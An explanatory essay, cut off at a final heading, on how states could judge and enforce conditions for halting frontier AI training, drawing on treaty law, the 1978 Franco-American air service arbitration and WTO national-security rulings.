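# Self-judging national determinations and unilateral enforcement of AI halt conditions

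## What is a halt condition, and what does it mean for each state to judge it?

A halt condition is a term in an agreement that obliges the parties, once a stated event occurs, to stop some part of the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Engineers train such a model by running an automatic procedure over large amounts of data, on thousands of specialized chips, to adjust the billions of numbers (parameters) that determine what the model does. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines a training run as any computation that optimizes an AI's parameters in this way. The definition includes later rounds of training that make a finished model more capable, so a developer could not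 escape a halt by calling its next run an adjustment.

A conditional halt is a commitment to stop training or deploying frontier AI if a stated condition comes about. By contrast, the halt that Scher and colleagues propose starts on the day a treaty enters into force. A conditional halt also differs from an Off Switch, which is the term Barnett and Scher (2025) use in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* for the technical, legal and institutional machinery for stopping on demand. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues for keeping that option open in case major governments come to see further development as an unacceptable risk. Having this machinery does not settle who decides when to use it.

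A halt starts when a defined event, the trigger, occurs. The trigger could be an amount of computation, a capability or an incident, and the choice affects how much is left to judgment. Computation is the easiest to check. Scher and colleagues measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary arithmetic steps of a training run. They would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring from 10^22 upward. But the count is only a proxy for danger, since nobody knows what scale of training produces a dangerous model. The number of operations needed for a given capability has also been falling about threefold a year. If that rate held for five years, a run at the legal limit would produce a model that would take about 240 times as much computation to train today.

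A capability trigger targets the danger itself, but Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that no one has yet specified capability levels in terms that would hold up against a party trying to get around them. Finke also considers incidents as a test for loosening a halt, and notes that it may be unclear whether an AI system or its user caused the harm, and that someone who wants the halt to continue could stage an incident. Someone who wanted a halt to begin could also stage one.

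### States A and B

Suppose two states, A and B, agree to stop training if any model can carry out AI research without human help. A believes B has such a model, but B denies it.

The trigger is realistic. Scher and colleagues want development to stop before AI can automate AI research, because such systems might produce superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, within months or a few years. By their standard, A and B have set the trigger too late. Once the model exists, copies of it can do research without any new training run, so governments would have to control how people use it as well as how they train its successors.

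A must establish both that B's model has the ability and that B kept training afterward, since having the model triggers the halt but only continuing breaks the agreement. Both facts are hard to establish. The phrase "without human help" may or may not exclude a model whose experiments a person approves once a week. B's denial may also be honest but wrong, because new ways of prompting can reveal abilities in an old model that its developers never saw.

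### Four decisions

A determination is a decision that the trigger has or has not occurred. Choosing the response, carrying it out, and deciding when it ends are separate tasks, and someone must do each.

A's possible responses vary widely in severity. A could treat B's conduct as a material breach, a violation serious enough to entitle other parties to suspend or end a treaty. It could take a countermeasure, a non-forcible act that would be unlawful if it did not respond to another state's prior breach, such as withholding chips promised to B in a trade agreement. Or it could launch a preventive strike, an attack meant to stop a future threat, as distinct from a pre-emptive strike against an imminent attack. Another state might well accept that A may judge whether the trigger has been met but deny that A may bomb a data center in response.

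The draft by Scher and colleagues shows how the four powers can be separated. Its halt is in force from the start, so the determination is about whether the halt has been violated rather than whether it has been triggered, but the structure is the same.

| Decision | Between A and B | In the draft of Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Determination | Can B's model do research unaided, and has B gone on training? | An Executive Council decides by consensus, or a single party acts on "credible evidence" |
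| Response | Protest, suspension, sanctions, sabotage or attack? | The Council can require monitoring or the surrender of chips and call for sanctions; a party acting alone chooses a "necessary and proportionate" measure |
| Execution | A, its allies or an international body? | Individual states |
| End | When may training resume, and when must A stop acting against B? | The halt has no end date; action against a violator stops when the coalition certifies that the activity has ceased, or when the acting state finds that the threat has |

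The Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and its proactive decisions need the consent of both. On a plain reading, each could block a finding against itself. Unilateral action would then be the only route left against either of them, which is the case that matters most. The Council reviews such action afterward, but a member that had acted could presumably block that verdict too. A smaller party has no seat or veto. Like any other party, it may act alone on credible evidence, though few small states could disable a rival's data centers.

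Finke instead recommends that a new organization propose the conditions for relaxing the halt, which the parties would then have to agree to. If they had not agreed after five years, they could extend the halt by two years or let it lapse. Any state could leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it, but no state could loosen the limits for everyone by itself. Finke also mentions proposals in which states hold the keys to one another's AI infrastructure and can shut it down by withholding them. Under those proposals, a state would make and enforce its determination in the same act, so a mistaken judgment would take effect at once.

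### Five arrangements

States can judge for themselves under at least five arrangements.

- A treaty that names no judge leaves A and B to auto-interpretation, each state's reading of its own and others' legal obligations where no court or body has authority to decide.
- A self-judging clause makes a state's own opinion the test, typically with the words "which it considers necessary", and leaves a court at most a good-faith review, a limited check on whether the judgment was honest and plausible and not on whether it was right.
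- A withdrawal clause lets a state leave the treaty, usually after notice and a statement of reasons.
- In an informal parallel halt, A and B each stop without a treaty and each watches the other, which lasts only as a self-enforcing agreement, one that each party keeps because breaking it would cost that party more, without an outside enforcer.
- A threat of unilateral force requires no agreement at all, as in mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), the form of deterrence proposed by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for dominance through AI.

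Self-judging words in a halt treaty can apply either to the duty to stop or to an exception from it. In the first case, a state must stop when it considers that the trigger has occurred. In the second, it may keep training when it considers this necessary for its security. The Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024) applies self-judging words to a duty. It would have each party assess the need for a moratorium or ban on certain uses of AI "where it considers such uses are incompatible" with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government therefore doesn't have to make the assessment unless it reaches that opinion.

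### False alarms and missed breaches

A state can misjudge a halt condition in two ways. It can find a violation that did not occur (a false alarm) or overlook one that did (a missed breach).

The harm from a false alarm depends on how A responds. If A leaves the agreement, it ends a halt that was working. If A sabotages B's data centers, it has attacked a state that kept its word, and B has reason to retaliate. If A misses a real breach, it keeps to the halt while B's model speeds up B's research. B may then gain a dominant position, or lose control of the system, which would endanger A as well. Finke puts the American lead over China at around seven months, so a Chinese breach that went unnoticed for less than a year could be enough to put China ahead.

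A little arithmetic shows why the identity of the judge matters even when everyone sees the same evidence. Let $p$ be the probability, in A's estimation, that B has broken the agreement. Let $F$ be the cost of acting on a false alarm and $M$ the cost of missing a real breach. Acting has an expected cost of $(1-p)F$ and waiting has one of $pM$, so A does better to act when

$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}.$$

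If A thinks a missed breach is nine times as bad as a false alarm, it should act at any probability above 10%. About nine in ten accusations made near that threshold would be false. A state that weighs the two errors equally would act only above 50%. This calculation favours action because it assumes that acting against a real breach succeeds and does no harm. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable. A government that agreed with them would set $M$ very high and might act on weak evidence, which a government that doubted the danger would see as aggression.

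### Why states want to judge, and why others object

Secrecy is one reason for a state to make the determination itself. A's best evidence may come from an intercepted message or an informant in B's laboratory, and showing it to an international body could expose the source. Scher and colleagues propose a division to receive such intelligence in confidence, but not an independent intelligence service, which they say would be unprecedented. The body would depend largely on what states chose to tell it. B also has secrets, and an inspector looking for a forbidden training run may see military or commercial work.

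The draft also sets a shorter deadline for clarification than the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows up to ten days. An accused state must acknowledge a concern within 36 hours and clarify within five days. If the Council calls for access to a suspected site, the state must open it within 24 hours. Scher and colleagues hope this is fast enough for states to wait for a ruling before they act, but they concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it deems necessary for its own security.

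Distrust is another reason for states to judge for themselves. The draft has the United States and China each run a separate verification effort, with access to everything the coalition's technical body collects, because its drafters expect both to insist on their own analysis. Finke adds that a government's view of the risks and benefits is likely to change faster for AI than in other fields. States will want a way out in case their view changes, and without one they are more likely to cheat.

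The first objection to letting each state judge is bias. If A competes with B, a finding against B may suit A. Companies with money at stake would also try to influence the outcome, as Finke expects them to do with any condition for relaxing a halt. Even an impartial state can be wrong because it lacks information. Barnett and Scher doubt that mutual threats of sabotage stay stable unless rivals can see clearly into each other's projects, and Scher and colleagues admit that intelligence services may be unable to see inside places such as military facilities. A state can also use an accusation as a pretext. The draft forbids states from using protective action for regime change or annexation and requires them to state its purpose publicly, but the review comes after the damage.

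The Biological Weapons Convention gives some idea of what happens when each state judges for itself. According to Finke, the United States has accused Russia and North Korea of violating it, and Russia has accused the United States. Such charges are sometimes true, since Boris Yeltsin admitted a violation while president of Russia, but an outsider who has only the accusations cannot tell which to believe. Finke rates a right to withdraw from a treaty over extraordinary events high on preserving sovereignty and low on accuracy and verifiability.

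### Is any AI halt treaty in force?

No treaty to halt the training of frontier AI was in force in early December 2026. In July, Finke described efforts toward an international agreement as still in very early stages. The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026) that the AI company Anthropic had suggested a global pause on the most powerful systems in June, while warning that if one company stopped alone, its rivals would race ahead. In Anthropic's view, a real pause would need developers in several countries to stop together under rules that everyone could verify.

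In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to government statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House text uses "Super Intelligence" as the administration's name for AI in general. A could use such a channel to raise its suspicion with B, but if B denied it, nobody would decide between them. In November the two presidents agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI, though *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how this will work. The United Nations has a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI governance, which *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes as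 bodies for assessing evidence and building shared agreement.

The nearest thing to a binding treaty is the final version of the Council of Europe's convention, which the Council calls the first legally binding international treaty of its kind. It had 21 signatories by June 2026. In October the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed one ratification, by the European Union, and no entry into force. Even in force, the convention would do little for A and B. The 2024 draft leaves out national defense, lets states exempt activities that protect their national security, and mostly excludes research on systems not yet available for use, which would normally include training a new frontier model.

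## Who decides whether a treaty has been broken when it names no judge?

When a treaty names no judge, each party decides for itself whether another party has broken it. This is the default in international law because a court can hear a case against a state only with that state's consent, whereas a company can be sued for breach of contract without its consent. A government that has secretly continued training AI during a halt has little reason to consent.

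*The Structural Principles of the International Legal System* (Talmon, 2012) quotes a 1924 judgment in which the Permanent Court of International Justice stated that its jurisdiction depends on states' consent. The same rule applies to its successor, the International Court of Justice (ICJ). States can accept the ICJ's jurisdiction through a clause in a treaty, as in the Genocide Convention, or through a general declaration that covers future disputes with other states that have made one. Many treaties have no such clause. The United States withdrew its general declaration in the 1980s, and China has none.

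A could not get around B's refusal by suing another country. In the Monetary Gold case of 1954, Italy claimed gold, arguing that Albania had wronged it. The ICJ declined to rule on the claim because it would have had to decide whether Albania had acted unlawfully, and Albania had not consented. By the same reasoning, A could not sue a country that sold chips to B if the case turned on whether B had broken the halt.

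The UN Security Council can bind member states, but any of its five permanent members can veto any decision that is not procedural. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on coercive measures. If A and B are the United States and China, each could veto coercive measures against itself.

Some states had attached reservations to the Genocide Convention, statements that they would not accept certain provisions, and other states objected. In 1951 the ICJ advised that each party could judge a reservation "individually and from its own standpoint", within the limits of the treaty's object and purpose. One party could therefore regard the reserving state as a member of the treaty while another did not. The Court's advice concerned reservations, but a similar split could follow an alleged breach of a halt. A might treat B as a violator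 while a third state, C, still treats B as a party in good standing.

### Interpretation and decision

In his 1953 essay *States as Organs of International Law and the Problem of Autointerpretation*, the lawyer Leo Gross distinguished autointerpretation, a state's own reading of a treaty, from autodecision, a supposed power to settle the matter for others as well. A state must interpret a treaty to carry it out. But if state A concludes that state B has broken the halt, that is only an interpretation. It may guide what A does, but it doesn't bind B, a third state, or a court that later takes the case, and it has the same legal weight as B's denial.

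The term "organs" in Gross's title comes from the legal theorist Hans Kelsen, who described international law as a primitive legal order. Such an order lacks the courts and police of a developed one, so the injured party establishes the wrong and punishes it. Kelsen held that the injured party does this on behalf of the community whose law authorizes the punishment. In his view, a state that takes reprisals is therefore an organ of international law, much as a judge is an organ of a state.

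The label matters because, as Hernández recounts in *Interpretative Authority and the International Judiciary*, Kelsen also thought that organs create law when they interpret it, while scholars only describe it. If A is an organ, its finding against B would resemble a minor judgment. But Kelsen did not think that a state's belief could make a breach real. If B had kept the agreement, A's reprisal would itself be a wrong, and no authority above the two states could decide whether the reprisal was lawful. Gross's description fits that position better, since A has only a claim and the willingness to act on it.

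Hersch Lauterpacht, later a judge of the ICJ, objected that a party should not be judge in its own cause. Domestic law also permits some self-help, such as pushing off an attacker, but the person may have to answer for it in court afterward. In 1930 lectures quoted in *Retaliation or Arbitration—or Both?* (1980), Lauterpacht called self-help a temporary authorization to act in the law's name. He thought it a serious mistake to equate self-help that a court will review with self-help that settles a real or supposed right for good.

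A draft convention published by Harvard researchers in 1935 turned this objection into a rule. A state that accused another of breaking a treaty could suspend its own performance while it sought a ruling from a competent tribunal, but only the ruling could definitively justify the suspension. Governments have not generally accepted a duty to seek such a ruling. In the 1960s, some members of the International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts codifications of international law, wanted the ICJ to have compulsory jurisdiction over terminations and suspensions for breach. The Commission settled for a weaker procedure, which it called the most that governments and its own members could agree on.

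### The Paris flights of 1978

The best-known modern ruling on self-judgment arose from a dispute between France and the United States over a change of aircraft. Since 1960 France had allowed American airlines to fly from the West Coast to Paris via London. In February 1978 Pan American World Airways (Pan Am) told the French aviation authority that it would resume the route in May and would switch from a Boeing 747 to a smaller 727 in London. The treaty regulated such changes on American and French territory but did not mention third countries. France concluded that it could refuse the change, while the United States concluded that Pan Am could go ahead. According to the award, reproduced in the United Nations' *Case concerning the Air Service Agreement of 27 March 1946* (1978), the two governments had apparently never discussed the point in more than thirty years.

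Pan Am flew anyway. French police wrote reports on the flights of 1 and 2 May. On 3 May they surrounded the 727 at Orly airport, and the captain had to fly back to London with the passengers still on board. The United States proposed binding arbitration the next day. On 9 May its airline regulator, the Civil Aeronautics Board, began a retaliation procedure by ordering two French airlines to file their schedules. France agreed to arbitration in principle on 13 May, but the Board went ahead with an order that would have stopped Air France's three weekly flights between Los Angeles and Paris for as long as France barred Pan Am. The order was due to take effect on 12 July, but the governments signed an arbitration agreement on 11 July and the Board dropped the order.

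On 9 December, the three arbitrators held by two votes to one that Pan Am could change aircraft in London, provided the flight remained one continuous service. They also advised unanimously that the United States had been entitled to retaliate. Unless particular treaties or organizations provide otherwise, they wrote, "each State establishes for itself its legal situation" in relation to other states. A state that believes another has violated an obligation may respond with countermeasures, within the limits on armed force.

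The tribunal required retaliation to be roughly equivalent to the breach, although the arbitrators admitted they could judge this only very approximately. They compared the importance of the principles at stake as well as the airlines' losses, and found that the American measures were not "clearly disproportionate". Paul Reuter, the French-appointed arbitrator, agreed with the result but thought serious doubts about proportionality remained. The tribunal also warned that retaliation can provoke further retaliation, and called it "a wager on the wisdom, not on the weakness" of the other side.

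A state may still retaliate while it negotiates, and even while it waits for an agreed tribunal to form, but it must do all it can to speed up the arbitration. Once the tribunal can act and can order interim protection, the state loses the right to begin countermeasures to the extent that the tribunal can achieve what they would have been for. The arbitrators conceded that the freedom to retaliate until then might be regrettable, but thought it might also make states more willing to accept arbitration.

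Reuter dissented on the meaning of the treaty. He thought it did not address third countries because the negotiators had disagreed about them and knowingly left the question open, so arbitrators who filled the gap would be legislating. A halt treaty could easily contain a similar gap. If A and B wrote "without human help" because they could not agree on a stricter definition, a tribunal that shared Reuter's view might refuse to supply one. Their dispute would also be harder than the one in 1978, when both governments knew what Pan Am had done and disagreed only about whether it was allowed. A and B would disagree about what B's model can do and whether B is still training it.

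### Acting at one's own risk

The award left some doubt about whether an honest belief in a breach is enough to justify retaliation. The arbitrators wrote repeatedly of an "alleged" breach and said they would assess the American action whether or not France had broken the agreement. The International Law Commission, in *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), rejected the idea that belief is enough. In the Commission's view, the tribunal had found a real French breach and had not decided what would follow from a mistaken belief in one. A state that retaliates on its own assessment does so at its own risk, and may be responsible for a wrongful act if the assessment is wrong.

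Under the Commission's rules, before A takes a countermeasure it must call on B to comply, then notify B of its decision and offer to negotiate. A can delay notice if it needs urgent measures to protect its rights, such as freezing B's assets before B moves them out of reach. A's purpose must be to get B to stop and make good the harm, not to punish B. A must aim the measure at B alone, end it as soon as B complies and, as far as possible, choose one that lets A resume its own obligations later. A may not use force or violate fundamental human rights, so bombing B's data centers could never be a lawful countermeasure.

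The response must also be commensurate with the injury, taking into account the gravity of the breach and the rights involved. A state can be right about the breach and still respond unlawfully. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed on a joint project on the Danube, which Hungary later refused to complete. The ICJ held in 1997 that Hungary's refusal was an unjustified breach. But Czechoslovakia had responded by diverting the river, which deprived Hungary of its fair share of the water, and the Court found the diversion disproportionate and therefore unlawful.

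A countermeasure leaves the treaty in force, but Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties offers the more drastic remedy of suspending or ending the treaty obligations themselves. The convention entered into force on 27 January 1980 (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, 1980). The United States has never ratified it, but lawyers regard many of its provisions as customary law, which binds states without ratification.

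Under Article 60, a material breach is either a repudiation of the treaty that the convention does not allow or a violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. Secretly continuing a forbidden training run would almost certainly qualify, but filing a report late probably would not. In a treaty with two parties, a material breach by one gives the other a ground to terminate the treaty or suspend all or part of it. A still has to invoke that ground and give notice under Article 65.

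When a treaty has more than two parties, those other than the violator can terminate or suspend it if they all agree. A party that the breach specially affects can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any party except the violator can suspend its own performance toward everyone if the breach radically changes every party's position. Disarmament treaties are the usual example of this last case. An AI halt resembles them because one state's secret training run may endanger all the others.

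### When may A resume training?

Suppose A stopped training because it thought the trigger had occurred, and now wants to resume because it believes B has cheated. Whether A may resume depends on what B has done and what any model can do, not on what A believes.

| What is true | Is B in breach? | Is A in breach if it resumes training? |
|---|---|---|
| No model can do research without human help | No, because the halt never began | No, even if A was wrong about B |
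| B's model can, but B stopped training | No | Yes, even if A's mistake was honest |
| B's model can, and B went on training | Yes | No, if A follows the procedure and keeps its response proportionate |
| B's model can, and B went on training, but A's response is excessive | Yes | Yes, if A relies on countermeasures |

A can therefore be wrong about B without breaking the law if nothing had triggered the halt. If A is right that B has a forbidden model, A still has no right to train, because the existence of that model obliges A to stop too. An honest mistake does not excuse A under the Commission's rule. *Retaliation or Arbitration—or Both?* suggests a milder variant, in which a tribunal would declare the retaliation unjustified but consider A's good faith when deciding whether A owed B compensation.

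Even if B has breached the treaty, A may do better to suspend it under Article 60 than to call its own training a countermeasure. Countermeasures are supposed to be reversible where possible, and although A could delete a trained model, its engineers would keep what they had learned. Withholding chips would be easier to reverse. Proportionality is also hard to measure. Answering a short training run with another short one looks defensible, but A may argue that B's gain in capability threatens its security and justifies a larger response.

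If C is also a party to the treaty, A owes its halt to C as well as to B. A countermeasure against B does not excuse a breach of A's duty to C, who has done nothing wrong. A would need C's agreement or would have to show that B's breach had radically changed the position of every party.

At first only A and B could say which row of the table applied, and neither could bind the other. They could later agree to submit the dispute to a tribunal, as the United States and France did. The UN General Assembly could ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion on the legal questions, but the opinion would not bind either state, and the Court would have trouble establishing secret facts. Other governments would form their own views and decide whether to trade with A or support sanctions against B.

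### Does self-judgment make the promise empty?

If each party may judge for itself whether an agreement has been kept, it can seem that neither has promised anything. Governments sometimes read treaties to suit themselves. In a dispute with the Netherlands over air services in 1974 and 1975, the United States used a new reading of a standard clause as a basis for retaliation. *Retaliation or Arbitration—or Both?* notes that a tribunal might well have rejected that reading.

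But the charge confuses whether a breach has occurred with whether anyone has authority to declare it. B's training either violates the treaty or does not, and a state that misjudges this incurs responsibility even if no court ever rules against it. The promise is therefore not legally empty. Whether it restrains anyone in practice depends on reciprocity, reputation and the prospect of a later ruling.

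Reciprocity works because B can adopt any reading of the treaty that A adopts. If A decides that a model is not working "without human help" when a person approves its experiments once a week, B can train the same kind of model. Retaliation can also deter. After the 1978 award, a US Senate committee reported that the power to retaliate had proved a persuasive deterrent against foreign restrictions on American airlines, although the committee was defending a bill to strengthen that power. Under a halt, however, the most obvious retaliation is to resume training, which would restore equality between A and B but defeat the treaty's purpose.

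A state known for inventing breaches will find it harder to get other states to sign agreements with it. This deters false accusations only if other governments can tell an invented breach from a real one. Anyone could see that French police had turned back a Pan Am flight. But when a government has to keep its evidence about a training run secret, others will struggle to tell whether it has any. That secrecy makes a false accusation easier to make and less likely to damage the accuser's reputation.

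A later ruling would meet Lauterpacht's objection, since A would have to justify itself to somebody independent. The 1978 arbitration suggests that this can work between friendly states with modest stakes. Even so, France complained that American pressure had forced it into concessions, including the fast timetable. The United States denied applying such pressure. *International Air Cargo Service* lists reasons governments prefer compromise to arbitration over air services: they lose control of the dispute when it goes to arbitration, they doubt that arbitrators are impartial, and they may suffer restrictions for a year or more while the case goes on. The winner may also gain little, because the loser can leave the agreement on twelve months' notice.

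Delay would be a worse problem for A and B. The award came seven months after the incident at Orly, which was quick for an arbitration, but seven months is also about Finke's estimate of the American lead over China in AI. B might finish its model before a tribunal ruled that it had cheated. If A had resumed training by mistake, a ruling against A could not restore the halt.

A treaty can replace self-judgment. Members of the World Trade Organization must obtain authorization from its dispute body before they retaliate, and the European Union's treaties rule out unilateral countermeasures between members. A and B could at least set up a standing tribunal in advance, with power to order interim measures within days. Under the Commission's rules, a dispute is pending before a standing court as soon as a state files it, but a dispute sent to a special tribunal is not pending until that tribunal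 has been set up. Even after a case was filed, A would have to suspend its countermeasures only once B had also stopped the violation. If the treaty did not say who decides whether B had stopped, A and B could disagree about that too until the tribunal ruled.

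## Can a security clause put a state's judgment beyond review?

A security clause can put part of a state's judgment beyond review. How much depends on the clause's wording and, in practice, on whether the losing state can stop a ruling from taking effect.

The best-known clause of this kind is Article XXI(b) of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 treaty whose text is now part of World Trade Organization (WTO) law. A government accused of breaking GATT's rules can use the article as a defense. It allows a state to take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" (reprinted in Weiler, Arato and colleagues, *International Trade Law Through the Cases*, 2025). The action must also relate to nuclear materials, relate to arms traffic or military supplies, or be "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

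The phrase "which it considers" plainly covers "necessary", but governments disagree about how much else it covers. If it covers only necessity, a tribunal can decide what counts as an essential security interest and whether there is an emergency. If it also covers the interests, the tribunal can decide only whether there is an emergency. If it covers the emergency too, the state's own declaration settles that question, and the defense succeeds whenever a government raises it.

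In a 2022 WTO dispute over labels on goods from Hong Kong, the United States argued that everything after "which" forms a single clause governed by the state's opinion. The panel disagreed, reasoning that interests can't be "taken", so "taken in time of war" has to describe the action. The emergency is then a separate condition, and the state's belief that one exists isn't enough to meet it. The panel admitted that "relating to", in the other two descriptions, could grammatically attach to either the action or the interests, but found that even then the sentence would need extra words to make those descriptions a matter of the state's opinion.

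### Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian goods

The first WTO panel to interpret GATT Article XXI, in 2019, ruled on restrictions that Russia imposed during its conflict with Ukraine. From January 2016, Russia required trucks and trains carrying Ukrainian goods to Kazakhstan to enter through Belarus instead of directly from Ukraine, and to carry identification seals and registration cards. In July it banned the transit of some goods unless it granted an exemption. Ukraine began a WTO case that September.

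Russia argued that the panel lost jurisdiction once Russia invoked Article XXI, because each member alone decides what its security requires. Russia did not try to show that it had followed the trade rules. The United States, a third party in the case, came to accept that the panel had jurisdiction but argued that no legal standard existed for judging a state's view of its own security.

In *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019), the WTO panel rejected both arguments. It explained that a tribunal has the power to decide how far its own jurisdiction extends. Russia's objection rested on one reading of Article XXI, so the panel had to interpret the article before it could accept the objection.

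The panel then held that the existence of an emergency is an objective fact. The three descriptions limit what a state may do in the name of security, and a limit that each state could define for itself would be useless. A tribunal can also establish whether there is a war and whether a government acted during it. The panel added that the WTO agreements are meant to make trade secure and predictable, which would be impossible if a member's obligations depended on its own will.

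The panel defined an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political and economic disputes, however serious, qualify only if they affect defense, military or public order interests.

Russia was reluctant to describe its emergency. It asked the panel a "hypothetical question" about a state whose neighbor suffers unrest and loses control of its border. It then pointed to a Ukrainian government report that mentioned the annexation of Crimea and a military conflict in the east. This was enough for the panel, since the facts were public. The UN General Assembly had recognized an armed conflict by December 2016, and several countries had imposed sanctions on Russia. The panel considered responsibility for the emergency irrelevant, so Russia could rely on the conflict even though the General Assembly had condemned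 Russia's occupation of Crimea.

Once the panel had found an emergency, it gave Russia much more freedom. A state may generally define its own essential security interests, which the panel understood as protecting its territory and population from external threats and keeping order at home. But it must do so in good faith and can't simply relabel a trade interest as a security interest. It must also articulate its interests well enough to show they are genuine, and the further the emergency is from war, the more the state has to say. Russia had articulated very little, but the panel found this "minimally satisfactory" because the emergency was so close to war.

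Finally, the panel asked whether the measures were so remote from the emergency that Russia could not plausibly have adopted them to protect its security. Ukraine argued that Russia was punishing it for choosing a trade agreement with the European Union (EU). The panel accepted that the 2016 measures were a direct response to that agreement, but it thought the agreement was connected to the events that led to the emergency. It found it plausible that Russia had restricted traffic across an insecure border for security reasons. It then left Russia to judge whether the measures were necessary, and did not ask whether a milder measure would have worked.

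Russia therefore won the case although it lost the argument about jurisdiction. The emergency was hard to deny, and the remaining tests were easy to pass. The plausibility test was also partly circular, since the panel inferred Russia's interests from the emergency and then checked the measures against it. When WTO members met to adopt the report in April 2019, the United States objected that the panel had made Russia's arguments on Russia's behalf, according to minutes that Weiler and colleagues reprint.

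### When the defense fails

A second panel applied the same tests in 2020 and reached a split result. In June 2017 Saudi Arabia cut all diplomatic and economic ties with Qatar, which it accused of supporting terrorism. Qatar complained that beIN, a sports broadcaster based in Doha, could no longer protect its copyrights in Saudi Arabia. Saudi measures had prevented beIN from hiring Saudi lawyers, and the authorities had not prosecuted beoutQ, a broadcaster that pirated beIN's programs. Saudi Arabia relied on the security exception in the WTO's agreement on intellectual property, which has the same wording as GATT's.

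Qatar objected that Saudi Arabia could not create an emergency by cutting ties and then use that emergency to justify cutting them. The panel still found that there was an emergency. It treated the complete break in ties, similar steps by other states, and the gravity of the Saudi accusations as evidence of a serious crisis, but took no position on whether the accusations were true. It also accepted "terrorism and extremism" as a sufficient description of the dangers Saudi Arabia wanted to protect itself from.

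The panel accepted that keeping Saudi lawyers away from beIN fitted a general policy of ending contact with Qataris, but failing to prosecute beoutQ did not. The authorities could have prosecuted beoutQ without dealing with any Qatari, because other victims of the piracy, including European football's governing body, had already sent them evidence. The panel therefore found it implausible that Saudi Arabia had left the piracy unpunished to protect its security.

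The United States lost four WTO cases in December 2022 because it could not show that there was an emergency. In 2018 it had cited national security to impose duties of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminum, which China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye challenged. The United States described the emergency mainly as a crisis of excess steelmaking capacity, according to the International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *Some Questions after the WTO Panel Reports on the U.S. Section 232 Tariffs* (2022). In China's case, the panel did not accept that the United States had acted in time of war or another emergency (WTO, 2022). Third World Network reports the same result in all four cases.

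The next dispute concerned a United States rule, issued in August 2020, that required goods from Hong Kong to be labelled "China" because Washington no longer considered the territory sufficiently autonomous. The panel concluded that a panel can review whether an emergency exists and that the United States had not demonstrated one (WTO, 2022). Chaisse and Olaoye (2023), in *United States—Origin Marking Requirement*, list some of its reasons: no WTO member had broken off relations with Hong Kong or China, and American measures against Hong Kong covered only certain areas. They think the panel set a high threshold and doubt that stronger evidence would have met it.

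| Measure | Was there an emergency? | Was the link to security plausible? | What became of the ruling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian transit restrictions | Yes | Yes | Members adopted it |
| Saudi denial of lawyers to beIN | Yes | Yes | Saudi Arabia appealed, then settled |
| Saudi failure to prosecute beoutQ | Yes | No | Saudi Arabia appealed, then settled |
| US steel and aluminum duties | No | Not decided | The United States appealed |
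| US labels for Hong Kong goods | No | Not decided | The United States appealed |

None of these panels overruled a government's opinion that a measure was necessary. They rejected the defense only when there was no emergency or when the measure had no plausible connection to one. Saudi Arabia's complete break with Qatar helped it prove an emergency, while the United States' continuing relations with Hong Kong weakened the US defense. These results may give governments an awkward incentive to react drastically rather than mildly.

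### Appeals that nobody can hear

A panel's ruling binds the parties only after it is adopted by the WTO's Dispute Settlement Body, which is made up of all WTO members. Adoption is nearly automatic unless one side appeals, in which case it must wait for a decision from the Appellate Body, a standing tribunal with seven seats. The United States has blocked new appointments to the tribunal, so since December 2019 it has had too few members to hear an appeal. The losing state can therefore appeal "into the void", as trade lawyers call it, and leave the ruling without legal effect indefinitely.

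The loser then has no duty under the ruling to change its measure, and the winner can't obtain authorization to retaliate. After Saudi Arabia appealed, its case with Qatar stopped until the two governments restored relations and settled. Qatar told the WTO in April 2022 that it would not seek adoption of the ruling. The United States appealed the Hong Kong ruling in January 2023. Chaisse and Olaoye suggest that this appeal may be self-contradictory, since the United States had disabled the body it was appealing to. It also appealed the rulings on its metal duties. In September 2025 the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) still listed China's case as pending on its page *Certain Measures on Steel and Aluminum Products*.

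The United States announced that it would keep the duties despite the ruling, according to FX Empire's *WTO finds U.S. metals import tariffs imposed by Trump were not justified*. A spokesperson said it would also keep the labels and would not "cede our judgment or decision-making over essential security matters", according to Semafor's *WTO rules US can't say Hong Kong products are made in China*.

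China had meanwhile retaliated on its own judgment. CSIS's *The WTO Panel Report on Chinese Tariffs* explains that China and several other governments treated the American duties as a safeguard, a temporary protection against a surge of imports. WTO rules sometimes let other countries offset a safeguard with duties. In 2023 a panel ruled against China's retaliation, and China, like the United States, appealed to a WTO body that could no longer hear cases. Panels had now found both countries in breach, but neither ruling was binding because the appeals could not be decided.

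Some members, including China and the EU, have agreed to send appeals in disputes between them to arbitrators instead. The United States has not joined them.

### What the United States proposes

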